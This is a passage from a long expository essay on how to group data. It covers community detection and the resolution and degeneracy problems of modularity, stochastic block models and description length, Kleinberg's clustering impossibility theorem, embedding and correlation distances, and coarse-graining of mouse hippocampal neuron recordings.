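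Other scores reduce the problem but don't settle what size a community should be. *Detecting communities using asymptotical Surprise* (2015) analyses a score that also merges neighbouring groups, but only in much longer rings. Some scores meet a formal definition of "resolution-limit-free", but *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method that makes every connected piece of a network one community meets it too. That method would return the whole ring as a single community.

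Another option is to report several levels of division, which makes sense when communities contain smaller communities, as university faculties contain departments. Each level of such a hierarchy has a good division, and there is no reason to call one of them the correct one. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) tests a method that finds these levels by repeatedly splitting communities. On a ring of 24 groups, the first level merged several groups in each of three runs, and the second level separated all 24.

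### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even at one level, the best division may not be unique. On the ring of 30 groups, the first group can pair with the second or with the thirtieth, and this choice determines all the other pairs. The two divisions have the same score but no merged pair in common. There are about 1.86 million ways to leave some groups single and merge the rest in neighbouring pairs, all scoring between 0.876 and 0.888.

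Good and colleagues show that this is typical of networks with many communities. If a network has $k$ sparsely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine connected groups, or over half a million for 20 groups. So as the number of clear communities grows, the best division gets harder to tell from the alternatives.

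They then sampled high-scoring divisions of the metabolic networks of three bacteria and compared pairs of divisions using the *variation of information*. This is the average number of bits needed to identify a node's community in one division when its community in the other is known, summed over both directions. It is a metric on divisions, and the two best divisions of the ring are 2 bits apart.

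In the 482-node network of *Treponema pallidum*, the sampled divisions disagreed even about the largest communities. When Good and colleagues kept the nine largest communities of each division and merged the rest, the average difference between divisions fell by only 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random network whose nodes had the same numbers of links. The two largest communities alone accounted for almost half of the difference. One high-scoring division is therefore an unreliable guide even to the network's main parts.

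### Factions or leaders in the karate club

Changing the score can also change the kind of group we find. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a network of social ties among 34 members of a karate club that had split into two factions. Peel, Larremore and Clauset analysed this network with a *stochastic block model* in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016). The model assigns every node to a group and assumes that the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. A group doesn't need many links inside it.

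Peel and colleagues found two separate clusters of good two-group divisions. One is centred on the factions, and the divisions in the other separate a few well-connected leaders from their followers. The leader–follower division fits the model better. They also tried a *degree-corrected* version of the model, which gives each node its own tendency to form links, so the grouping is no longer needed to explain why some people have more ties than others. The best division is then closer to the factions.

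The network of eight people gives a similar conflict. Suppose we know the groups and the link probabilities, and want to record which of the 28 possible friendships exist. If Ana and Ben are one group and their six friends the other, this takes 12 bits, because only the 12 pairs between the groups are uncertain, and half of them are friends. If the groups are Ana's side and Ben's side, it takes 17.4 bits. The first grouping, by role, is therefore better under the block model, even though its modularity is −0.37. The two measures disagree because modularity measures how far friendships stay inside groups, while the block model measures how well the groups predict friendships.

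Nor does everyone divide the club in two. *Automatic detection of multilevel communities* (2022) reports divisions into four and five communities at different levels.

### Recorded attributes are not the correct answer

Researchers often test a method by checking whether its communities match a recorded attribute, such as the faction each karate club member joined. Peel and colleagues object that the result depends on which attribute somebody happened to record. The degree-corrected model matches the karate club's factions better than the plain model does. If Zachary had recorded only who the club's four officers were, the plain model might have done better on the same network.

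One member had more ties to the president's group but joined the instructor's. He was two weeks from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice under the president. A method that puts him with the president describes his ties correctly even though it gets his faction wrong.

A mismatch can also mean that the attribute has nothing to do with the links, that it reflects a different aspect of the network, or that the network has no detectable communities. To test whether an attribute is relevant, Peel and colleagues group the nodes by it, calculate how many bits the block model needs to record the links, and repeat the calculation with the labels shuffled. In a friendship network from a law firm, four out of five recorded attributes required fewer bits than shuffled labels at the 5% significance level. All four are related to who is friends with whom, so treating one of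 them as the correct division would be arbitrary.

### Is any method best for every network?

Peel and colleagues also prove that different processes, starting from different groups, can produce the same network. The links alone therefore can't identify the groups behind them with certainty. They add a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which every method has the same average accuracy over all possible community detection problems. (Kleinberg's theorem, which the next section explains, sets a different kind of limit on grouping points by distance.)

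The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because its average gives full weight to problems in which the groups have no connection with the links, and few people need to solve those. Peel and colleagues stress that one method can still be better than another on a narrower class of problems, such as gene networks. We need some idea of how the links formed to take advantage of this.

### Stating a model and comparing description lengths

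A statistician can reply that the problem is well defined once we state a model. Peixoto (2021) argues in a review that we should generally prefer methods based on explicit models, because they can separate structure from randomness. Modularity alone doesn't do this, since even a purely random network has divisions with positive scores.

With a stochastic block model, we can compare divisions by their *description length*:

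$$\Sigma = -\log_2 P(\text{links} \mid \text{groups, parameters}) - \log_2 P(\text{groups, parameters}).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to record the links once we know the groups and the model's parameters. The second is the number needed to record the groups and parameters. Adding groups usually reduces the first term but increases the second. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) explains that the division with the shortest description is also the most probable. *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length* (2023) calculates the odds between two divisions from the difference in their description lengths. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favor of the division with the shorter description, so a division whose description is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable.

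Suppose we treat all numbers of groups, group sizes and link counts as equally likely in advance. Describing the eight-person network then takes 34.3 bits with Ana's and Ben's sides as groups, 29.2 bits with leaders and followers as groups, and 28.0 bits with no division. Eight people are too few to justify either division.

This answer depends on the model, and several divisions can still be almost equally probable. In *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (2021), Peixoto therefore samples many divisions in proportion to their probability. In his example of a network of political books that people bought together, the most probable division has three groups, which correspond to liberal, conservative and neutral books. Two other ways of reducing the sample to one division each give five groups, but the groups differ between the two.

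Peixoto compares a forced consensus to the mean of a distribution with two peaks, which may be far from either peak. He assigned 100 nodes to four groups at random, many times, and looked for a consensus. One method returned a single group, another returned four, and a third returned more and more groups as the sample grew. None of these results showed that the divisions had nothing in common. He instead sorts the sampled divisions into clusters whose members broadly agree and reports a separate consensus for each cluster, so researchers can weigh several explanations of the same network.

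### Communities too faint to detect

Some groups affect the links but are impossible to find from them. Suppose people belong to two equal groups, friendships form independently at random, and a fraction $e$ of them cross between the groups. Around any one person, a large sparse network looks like a tree. Knowing someone's group gives a noisy clue about their friends' groups, just as a parent's bit gives a noisy clue about its children's on the branching tree described earlier. The same condition decides whether the clues survive:

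$$c\,(1-2e)^2 > 1,$$

where $c$ is the average number of friends. Below this *detectability threshold*, which Aurelien Decelle and colleagues identified in 2011, no method that uses only the links can do better than guessing in a large network.

If people average ten friends each, the groups are detectable only if fewer than about 34% of friendships cross between them. If 40% cross, people still favour their own group, but the groups are detectable only if people average more than 25 friends each.

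In simulated networks below the threshold, Peel and colleagues' shuffling test could still detect a relationship between the links and node labels correlated with the hidden groups. Failing to find communities therefore does not prove that the groups have no effect on the links.

### Which divisions are stable?

*Community membership consistency applied to corporate board interlock networks* (2020) uses a simple measure of stability. If a fraction $c_{ij}$ of the divisions put nodes $i$ and $j$ together, their consistency is

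$$s_{ij} = 2\,|c_{ij} - 0.5|.$$

It is 1 if the divisions all agree about the pair and 0 if they are evenly split.

On the ring of 30 groups, the two best divisions both keep the five members of each group together, so any two members of the same group have a consistency of 1. Members of neighbouring groups are together in one division and apart in the other, so their consistency is 0. Comparing the two divisions therefore reveals the groups of five, although they aren't separate communities in either division.

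A program that always returns the same division would be perfectly consistent even on a random network, so it matters how the divisions were produced. *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks* (2024) reports that, on artificial networks with known groups, combining the results of several algorithms gave more accurate communities than combining repeated runs of one. But *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) warns that combining results assumes a single representative division exists, while some nodes may have no clear community.

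A group of nodes is a good candidate for a feature of the network if it stays together in most high-scoring divisions, several methods find it, and including it gives a shorter description of the network than using no groups. The groups of five on the ring pass the first test, but the merged pairs don't. The karate club's factions and its split into leaders and followers are both worth reporting, as long as each is reported with the model that supports it.

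Nodes without a stable community can be left out of every block. Wentworth and Lorell leave space between their chunks of gas, and omitting the uncertain nodes could serve the same purpose in a network. In the survey, leaving the misplaced Lyon resident out of both blocks would have kept the mediation error at zero.

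## Do the distances between data points determine how they should be grouped?

Community detection uses only the links of a network, but often we know a distance between every pair of data points. *Clustering* divides the points into groups, called clusters, so that points in the same cluster are close together. People who agree on every distance can still disagree about the clusters, and a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg shows that no clustering method can simultaneously meet three conditions that each seem reasonable.

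### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, defines a *clustering function* $f$ as any rule that takes the distances $d$ between $n$ points and returns a partition of those points. The distances have to be symmetric, and zero only between a point and itself. They don't have to obey the triangle inequality, although the theorem also holds if they do. The three conditions are:

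- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition, so it makes no difference whether we measure in miles or kilometres.
- *Richness*: for every partition of the points, there are some distances for which $f$ returns it.
- *Consistency*: the partition stays the same if we shrink distances within its clusters and stretch distances between them. We may also leave some distances unchanged.

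The theorem states that for $n \ge 2$, no clustering function satisfies all three conditions. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that the first two already conflict when there are only two points. Any distance between two points is a multiple of any other, so a scale-invariant function always returns the same partition.

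For more points, the main step of the proof is to show that a function that satisfies both scale invariance and consistency can never return both a partition and a *refinement* of it. One partition refines another if it splits some of the other's clusters and leaves the rest unchanged.

To see why, take four points A, B, C and D. Suppose $f$ returns {A, B}, {C, D} for some distances and {A}, {B}, {C, D} for others. By consistency, $f$ must return each partition whenever the distances within its clusters are small enough and those between them are large enough. Say that "small enough" means at most 1 and "large enough" means at least 10 (the argument works for any thresholds). Put C and D 0.05 apart, A and B 1 apart, and all other pairs 10 apart. Then $f$ must return {A, B}, {C, D}. If we multiply all the distances by 10, C and D are 0.5 apart, A and B are 10 apart, and the other pairs are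 100 apart, so $f$ must return {A}, {B}, {C, D}. But scale invariance requires the same partition both times.

The three conditions can't hold together, because richness requires $f$ to be able to return every partition, including many that refine others. If a function satisfies the other two conditions and puts all the points in one cluster for even one set of distances, it must do so for every set of distances.

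*Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves a similar theorem for connected graphs in which only linked nodes have a distance, so we can't avoid the problem by using a network.

### One method with three stopping rules

*Single linkage* starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. For points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, it first merges 0 and 1, which are 1 apart. It then adds 3, which is 2 from 1, and finally 7, which is 4 from 3.

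To get a partition, we have to stop it somewhere. Kleinberg considers three stopping rules, each of which satisfies two of the conditions and violates the other. With the settings below, all three rules return {0, 1}, {3}, {7}.

| When to stop merging | Setting | Condition given up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed number of clusters | 3 | Richness | Points at 0, 1, 100 and 102 still form three clusters |
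| Above a fixed distance | 1.5 | Scale invariance | Doubling every distance leaves each point on its own |
| Above a fixed fraction of the largest distance | 0.2 | Consistency | Moving the last point from 7 to 12 merges 3 with {0, 1} |

In the last example, the largest distance rises from 7 to 12, so the limit for merging rises from 1.4 to 2.4. The limit now exceeds the gap of 2 between the points at 1 and 3, so their clusters merge. Consistency would require the same partition as before, because we only moved one cluster farther from the others.

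Other popular methods don't do better. *K-means*, for example, chooses $k$ centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from points to their nearest centre, and Kleinberg proves that it violates consistency for every $k \ge 2$. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) observes that the conditions can't distinguish any other approach from single linkage, since single linkage can satisfy any two of them.

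### Is consistency a reasonable condition?

The theorem rules out a single rule that meets all the conditions for every possible set of distances, but a particular dataset may still have a good partition. Sometimes we also have good reason to give up one of the conditions. A planner who wants groups of houses within walking distance of each other needs a limit in metres and can give up scale invariance. Kadanoff's 3 × 3 blocks also have a fixed length. A fixed limit is harder to justify when the unit of distance has no meaning outside the dataset.

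The usual objection is to consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David show in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that stretching the distances between six good clusters can produce data that fit three clusters better. For example, suppose six towns stand at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km along a road, and we move them to 0, 10, 100, 110, 200 and 210 km. No two towns have moved closer together, but they now form three obvious pairs.

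I think this objection is right. The change doesn't make the six towns any less distinct, but it creates a competing grouping, and a consistent function can never switch to it.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to scores for partitions. Their version of consistency requires that a partition's score not get worse when distances within its clusters shrink and distances between them grow, though another partition's score may improve more. Several scores satisfy this condition as well as scale invariance and richness.

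One of these scores is called *weakest link*. For single points on a line, when each cluster is an unbroken stretch, it is the largest gap between neighbours within a cluster divided by the smallest gap between clusters, so lower is better. On 0, 1, 3 and 7, the partition {0, 1}, {3}, {7} scores 1/2 and {0, 1, 3}, {7} scores 2/4, so they tie. If we move the last point to 12, the first partition still scores 1/2 but the second now scores 2/9, which seems sensible. However, many scores satisfy the conditions, and we still have to choose one.

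Another solution is to fix the number of clusters in advance and weaken richness so that it only requires every partition into that many clusters to be possible. Zadeh and Ben-David, in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012), show that the three conditions are then compatible. Single linkage satisfies all three, and adding two further conditions makes it the only method that satisfies them all. But the distances don't determine how many clusters to use.

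### Keeping every level

A *hierarchical* method returns the whole tree of merges, so it doesn't have to choose a stopping point. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7, the tree contains both {0, 1} and {0, 1, 3}. Carlsson and Mémoli prove in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (2010) that exactly one hierarchical method satisfies a set of conditions similar to Kleinberg's. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) explains that this method is single linkage.

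Single linkage is the only method that satisfies these conditions, but it isn't the best choice for every purpose. Suppose neighbouring houses are 50 metres apart, both within two towns and along the road that joins them. Single linkage merges the two towns at the same distance as it merges next-door neighbours.

Whether the method is unique also depends on the exact conditions. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) use conditions closer to Kleinberg's and ignore the distances at which clusters merge. They find that infinitely many methods satisfy these conditions, including a version of single linkage that merges all tied clusters at once. For some distances, a cluster from one of these methods partly overlaps a cluster from another, so the two clusters can't belong to the same tree.

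But the methods do agree about clusters that are far enough from everything else. For a cluster $C$, Kuroda and colleagues define

$$\varrho(C) = \frac{\text{largest distance between two points in } C}{\text{smallest distance from a point in } C \text{ to a point outside it}}.$$

Here $\varrho$ is 1/2 for {0, 1} and 3/4 for {0, 1, 3}. They prove that every method satisfying their conditions has a limit for each cluster size, and the method's tree contains every cluster of that size with $\varrho$ below the limit. So the trees from any finite collection of these methods share every cluster with $\varrho$ below the lowest limit for its size. Across all such methods, though, the limits can be arbitrarily close to zero, and no cluster larger than a single point and smaller than the whole dataset is certain to appear.

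With one more condition, distances can determine part of a hierarchy. Some sets of distances already describe a tree, in which the distance between two points is the height at which their branches meet. If we require a method to return that tree, then for any distances it must include every cluster with $\varrho < 1$. Both {0, 1} and {0, 1, 3} have $\varrho < 1$, and Kuroda and colleagues report that real datasets contain many such clusters. However, the distances still don't single out one level of the hierarchy as the right partition.

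### Changing the units can change the groups

All of these results take the distances as given. In practice, people usually calculate the distances from other measurements, and they have to choose how.

The points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3) are the corners of a rectangle. The nearest pairs are 2 apart and share the second coordinate. If we measure the first coordinate in a unit half as large, its values double, so these pairs are now 4 apart, while points that share the first coordinate are still 3 apart. A method that pairs nearest neighbours therefore pairs the same objects differently after the change of unit.

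Scale invariance does not help here, because it applies only when all distances change by the same factor. A common remedy is to *standardize* the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the units, but in this case it turns the rectangle into a square, so the nearest pairs are tied.

We face the same choice in the survey of nurses and teachers. If one coordinate recorded each person's city and the other their profession, the relative weight of the two coordinates would determine whether we grouped people by city or by profession.

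### How far apart are two documents?

A collection of documents has no coordinates until someone chooses what to measure. The simplest option is word overlap, which represents each document by its word counts. Suppose a short article uses "court" three times and "goal" once, written as (3, 1). A longer article has the counts (30, 10), and another short one has (1, 3). The straight-line distance from the first article is about 2.8 to the other short one and 28 to the long one.

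*Cosine similarity* ignores length and compares only direction:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The first article's cosine similarity is 1 to the long article and 0.6 to the other short one, so the long article becomes its nearest neighbour. *Spherical Double K-Means* (2025) recommends cosine similarity for text for this reason. But documents with no words in common have a similarity of zero even if they mean the same thing. "The physician treated the patient" is as far from "A doctor saw someone ill" as from any sentence about volcanoes that shares none of its words.

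For academic papers, we can use citations instead, counting either the citation links that separate two papers or the references they share. This can connect papers that use different words, but a citation may have little to do with a paper's subject. A cancer trial and a study of engine failures may both cite the same statistical method, while two papers on the same disease that appeared in the same week may not cite each other. Most news articles and emails have no formal citations.

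*Embedding models* turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so they can place the physician near the doctor. By this measure, a newspaper report of the cancer trial would probably be close to the original paper, while citation links would place the paper closer to the engine study. Which measure is more useful depends on whether we want to group papers by topic or by method.

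### Does cosine similarity measure similarity?

Embeddings pose their own problem because training may leave their scaling undetermined. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) study simple linear models of the kind that recommend films or products. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item. To predict whether a user will choose an item, it multiplies their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.

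Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all predictions stay the same, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. If we divide the items' first coordinate by three instead, the similarity is −0.8.

Whether this freedom exists depends on how training penalizes large numbers. Steck and colleagues prove that one common penalty allows any such rescaling. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Another common penalty fixes the scaling, but they leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best ones. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different permitted scalings produced very different similarities.

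Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault. He argues that if training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling is impossible because it would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, since the vectors were already learned with an arbitrary scaling.

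This is a good defence of many modern text embeddings, but the proof has a gap because rescaling coordinates can sometimes change similarities without changing lengths. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a similarity of 0.5. This is unlikely when many items point in varied directions, so the reply should usually hold in practice. Even then, it shows only that one training procedure gives definite similarities. A model trained on different texts, or for a different task, can give different but equally definite similarities.

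### Distances in high dimensions

Text embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and distances between points with that many coordinates can become nearly equal. Suppose each coordinate of each point is an independent random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With two coordinates, the farthest of 1,000 points from a given point is typically dozens of times as far away as the nearest. With 1,000 coordinates, the farthest is only about 13% farther away than the nearest.

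This can hide groups that are easy to see in another way. If two groups of such points differ only by a shift of 10 in one coordinate, that coordinate alone separates them almost perfectly. But the typical distance between points in different groups is 45.8, compared with 44.7 within a group, and both vary by about 1. A random pair from different groups is closer together than a random pair from the same group about 22% of the time.

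Single linkage would do badly here because it relies on distances between individual points. K-means could do much better if it found the centres of the two groups, because the 999 uninformative coordinates add nearly the same amount to a point's distance from either centre. Real embeddings are less extreme than this example because their coordinates are correlated, which makes them behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

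### Do different embeddings give different clusters?

*Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts* (2026) repeated its clustering with several embedding models and scored the results with the V-measure, which compares clusters with known labels. Each model's performance varied across datasets, so a model that works well on one may not work well on another.

*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranked embedding models by how well they matched people's judgements of which texts belong together. This ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the models' ranking on MMTEB, a general benchmark for text embeddings. Models that do well on the benchmark tend to match people better, but there are many exceptions.

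These experiments measure agreement with labels or people, not agreement between models. Two models could match the same labels equally well and still differ on many documents. Labels also reflect what somebody chose to record, as Peel and colleagues argued about networks.

Many studies make both kinds of choice. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) treats 363 US metropolitan areas as documents, embeds them with five models, and clusters them with k-means. It uses five clusters to balance interpretability and flexibility. As with communities in networks, a cluster is more credible if it still appears when the embedding model and the number of clusters change.

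Even a reliable cluster may not be a good block for finding a natural latent. If we cluster news articles by topic and use the clusters as blocks, the natural latent can contain only what we can learn from every cluster, such as the newspaper's house style. The latent over the two cities in the survey left out the rain for the same reason. To make a topic the latent, we would have to put articles on that topic into different blocks.

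## Can distance be defined by correlation without arguing in a circle?

Many datasets have no coordinates or links but record the same variables many times. Examples include the daily returns of stocks, the firing of neurons, and the activations of an artificial network on many inputs. In these datasets, we can call two variables near each other if they are strongly correlated.

Defining distance by correlation seems to make the argument about abstraction circular. On a grid, we measure distance with a ruler and find that correlation falls as distance grows. If "far apart" means "weakly correlated", correlation falls with distance by definition, so that fact can't explain why a small summary is enough.

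### Three ways to turn correlation into distance

Three common formulas, for variables $X$ and $Y$ with correlation $r$, are

$$-\ln|r|, \qquad \sqrt{2(1-r)}, \qquad S(X,Y) - I(X,Y).$$

The first is a logarithmic distance. The second, which the physicist Rosario Mantegna used for stock returns, is the root-mean-square difference between the two variables after rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The third is the variation of information, measured in bits, which Good and colleagues used to compare divisions of a network.

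For two fair coins, the formulas give these distances:

| Distance | Always equal | Independent | Always opposite | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0 | infinite | 0 | No |
| Mantegna's | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | Yes |
| Variation of information | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Yes |

The last two are metrics if we treat variables at zero distance as the same point. The logarithmic distance violates the triangle inequality. If $Y$ is the sum of two independent coin flips, its correlation with each flip is 0.71, so $Y$ is 0.35 from each, but the flips are infinitely far from each other.

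The formulas also differ in which things are near. Mantegna's distance is largest between two stocks that always move in opposite directions, although each perfectly predicts the other. The variation of information is small between rare events, even unrelated ones. Two unrelated events that each happen 1% of the time are only 0.16 bits apart, because neither takes many bits to describe, while two fair coins that agree 95% of the time are 0.57 bits apart. Dividing by $S(X,Y)$ corrects this and still gives a metric, with distances of 1 for the unrelated events and 0.45 for the coins.

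### What the definition guarantees

If the distance between two variables with correlation $r$ is defined as $d = -\ln|r|$, then $|r| = e^{-d}$, so correlation decays exponentially with distance in every dataset. This holds even when 1,000 variables all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Every pair is then 0.69 apart, and no part of the system is far from any other.

Choosing blocks because they are nearly independent also makes it hard to find a useful natural latent, because the blocks have almost nothing in common and the latent is close to a constant.

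In the survey of nurses and teachers, the records of two people have 0.19 bits of mutual information if the people share both city and profession, 0.096 bits if they share only one, and none if they share neither. Mutual information therefore correctly identifies the four city-profession groups. But these groups have no natural latent, and since sharing a city and sharing a profession both give 0.096 bits, there is no reason to merge the groups by city rather than by profession.

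### Tests that the data can fail

The definition sets the distance between each pair of variables, but it doesn't determine how those distances relate to one another. Suppose three variables form a Markov chain, like the line of bits, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. The ends then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The logarithmic distance is 0.223 between neighbours and 0.446 between the ends, so the distances add as they would for three towns along a straight road.

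This could have turned out differently, because if we know only that the two neighbouring correlations are 0.8, the third can be anything from 0.28 to 1. If it were also 0.8, each pair of variables would be 0.223 apart and we could reject the chain.

A similar test applies to trees. Distances along the branches of a tree obey the *four-point condition*. Any four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we add the distances within the two pairs, and the two largest of the three totals must be equal. Suppose A and B each depend on one hidden variable, C and D each depend on another, and the two hidden variables depend on each other, with a correlation of 0.8 along every link. The totals are 0.89, 1.34 and 1.34, so the condition holds. For four magnetic spins in a ring, with correlations of 0.59 between neighbours and 0.47 between opposite spins, the totals are 1.06,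 1.06 and 1.51, so these distances don't fit any tree.

We can also check whether the variables fit on a flat map. A thousand variables have 499,500 distances between them, but only 2,000 coordinates on a plane. If those coordinates reproduce the distances well, the data have a structure that doesn't follow from the definition of distance. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because a thousand variables that are all equally far apart would need 999 dimensions.

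Finally, we can calculate the distances from one half of the data and test them on the other. This guards against chance correlations, which are a serious risk when we search for the strongest pairs. Suppose the chance correlations among 1,500 unrelated variables follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the 1.1 million correlations will typically be about 0.15, five standard deviations from zero, but it will probably disappear in new data.

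In 2016 the physicists ChunJun Cao, Sean Carroll and Spyridon Michalakis used the same strategy to ask whether space could emerge from quantum mechanics. They start with a quantum system divided into parts and treat parts with more mutual information as closer together. They then look for the number of dimensions in which these distances fit best. A randomly chosen quantum state generally has no low-dimensional geometry, so finding one distinguishes the state from most others. However, the method still needs the division into parts as an input.

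### Dependence that no pair reveals

Two fair coin tosses give independent bits $X$ and $Y$. Their *exclusive or*, $Z$, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so all three pairwise distances are as large as they can be, even though any two of the bits determine the third.

If we put $X$ and $Y$ in one block and $Z$ in another, $Z$ is an exact natural latent that carries one bit. A method that uses only distances between pairs would not find it, because those distances are the same as for three unrelated coin flips. Checking larger groups quickly takes much more computation, since 1,000 variables have about 166 million groups of three.

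How much pairwise correlations miss depends on the data. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) reviews models built only from the measured average activity of each neuron and the measured correlations between pairs. In some networks, these models predict the correlations among groups of three neurons extremely well. Pairwise correlations therefore seem to capture most of the dependence in those networks, but we can't assume the same for other data.

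### Merging correlated neurons

In *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues used correlation to apply Kadanoff's method to the brain. They recorded 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, for 40 minutes while the mouse ran along a virtual track. They recorded 30 frames per second and marked each neuron as active or silent in every frame.

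Physical distance is a poor guide to which neurons affect each other. Neighbouring cells in the recording were about 8 micrometres apart, but a cell can contact others more than 100 micrometres away. The first report of the experiment, *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (2018), notes that when interactions are local, variables correlate most strongly with their spatial neighbours. The researchers therefore treated the most correlated neurons as neighbours.

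The researchers paired the two most correlated neurons, then the two most correlated of those remaining, and so on until every neuron had a partner. They summed each pair's activity into one variable. They then recalculated the correlations and merged the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on up to clusters of 256.

The variance of a cluster's activity grew as $K^{1.4}$, where $K$ is the number of neurons in it. The exponent would be 1 for independent neurons and 2 for perfectly correlated ones. The typical time of the fluctuations grew as $K^{0.16}$, so a cluster of 256 neurons fluctuated about half as fast as a pair. Physicists call such power laws *scaling* and often take them as a sign that a system is near a critical point.

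Choosing the most correlated pairs partly guarantees the first result. When two clusters with equal variance and correlation $r$ merge, the variance is multiplied by $2(1+r)$. The procedure selects pairs with high $r$, so we should expect an exponent above 1. But an exponent of 1.4 at every step, from single neurons to clusters of 128, requires $r$ to stay at about 0.32, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. If correlations had a limited range, the clusters would eventually become independent and the exponent would fall to 1.

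Meshulam and colleagues showed that the procedure doesn't produce scaling from just any data. When they shifted each neuron's record by a different random amount of time, which destroys the real correlations, the variance grew in proportion to $K$. A simulated network with random connections didn't follow a power law. Simulated *place cells*, neurons that are active only when the mouse is at a particular place, didn't follow one either, even though the researchers copied each cell's response to position from the recording.

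The slowing of larger clusters is also informative because the procedure uses only correlations between neurons at the same moment and no information about how long their activity lasts.

The mouse's position on the track gives another independent check, because the merging procedure had no information about it. About half of the recorded neurons were place cells, and the first round of merging tended to pair place cells that responded to nearby places. The correlation distance therefore recovered part of a real space outside the brain. It matched physical distance inside the brain much less closely. In the first round, 21% of cells joined their nearest physical neighbour, but clusters of 16 were spread out almost as widely as cells chosen at random.

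Meshulam and colleagues also suggest giving each neuron coordinates in an abstract space where correlation falls steadily with distance. Merging neurons would then be close to averaging over small regions of that space, as Kadanoff did with magnets. If a few coordinates per neuron were enough, this would pass the map test described above.

### Can hidden variables produce the same scaling?

*Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman, 2020) reports similar results from simulated neurons that don't affect one another. Each of the 1,024 neurons responds to its own random mixture of ten slowly changing hidden variables, which could represent, for example, arousal or head direction. Half the neurons also respond to position. The table compares the exponents from this model with those that Meshulam and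 colleagues measured in three mice.

| Quantity | Grows as | Three mice | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster's activity | $K^{\alpha}$ | 1.40, 1.56, 1.73 | 1.37 |
| Minus the logarithm of the probability that a whole cluster is silent | $K^{\beta}$ | 0.88, 0.89, 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Variance of the $n$th strongest pattern of activity in a cluster | $(K/n)^{\mu}$ | 0.71, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.65 |
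| Typical time of fluctuations | $K^{z}$ | 0.16, 0.17, 0.34 | 0.27 |

Morrell and colleagues describe the match as within experimental error. This is generous for the probability of silence, which is 0.84 ± 0.01 in the model and 0.88 ± 0.01 in the first mouse. Still, the model reproduces the overall behaviour over a wide range of settings. It needs at least five hidden variables that affect at least half of the neurons, and position alone never produced the scaling.

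Two neurons in this model are correlated if they respond to the hidden variables in similar ways. The merging procedure therefore finds neighbours in a space of responses, although no signal passes between them. Unlike nearness in physical space, a short correlation distance doesn't show what can influence what.

In this model, a small summary can be enough because the neurons have few inputs in common, and information doesn't have to fade with distance. Given the ten hidden variables and the mouse's position, the neurons are independent at any given moment, so these variables satisfy mediation over any blocks of neurons. If each of two large blocks is enough to estimate the variables accurately, the variables are also redundant and form an approximate natural latent.

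*Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023) extended the argument to neural avalanches, which are unbroken periods in which at least one neuron is active. Researchers often cite power laws in the size and duration of avalanches as evidence that the brain is near a critical point. A model with five hidden variables produced these power laws without careful tuning. The hidden variables could come from other brain areas or arise within the network.

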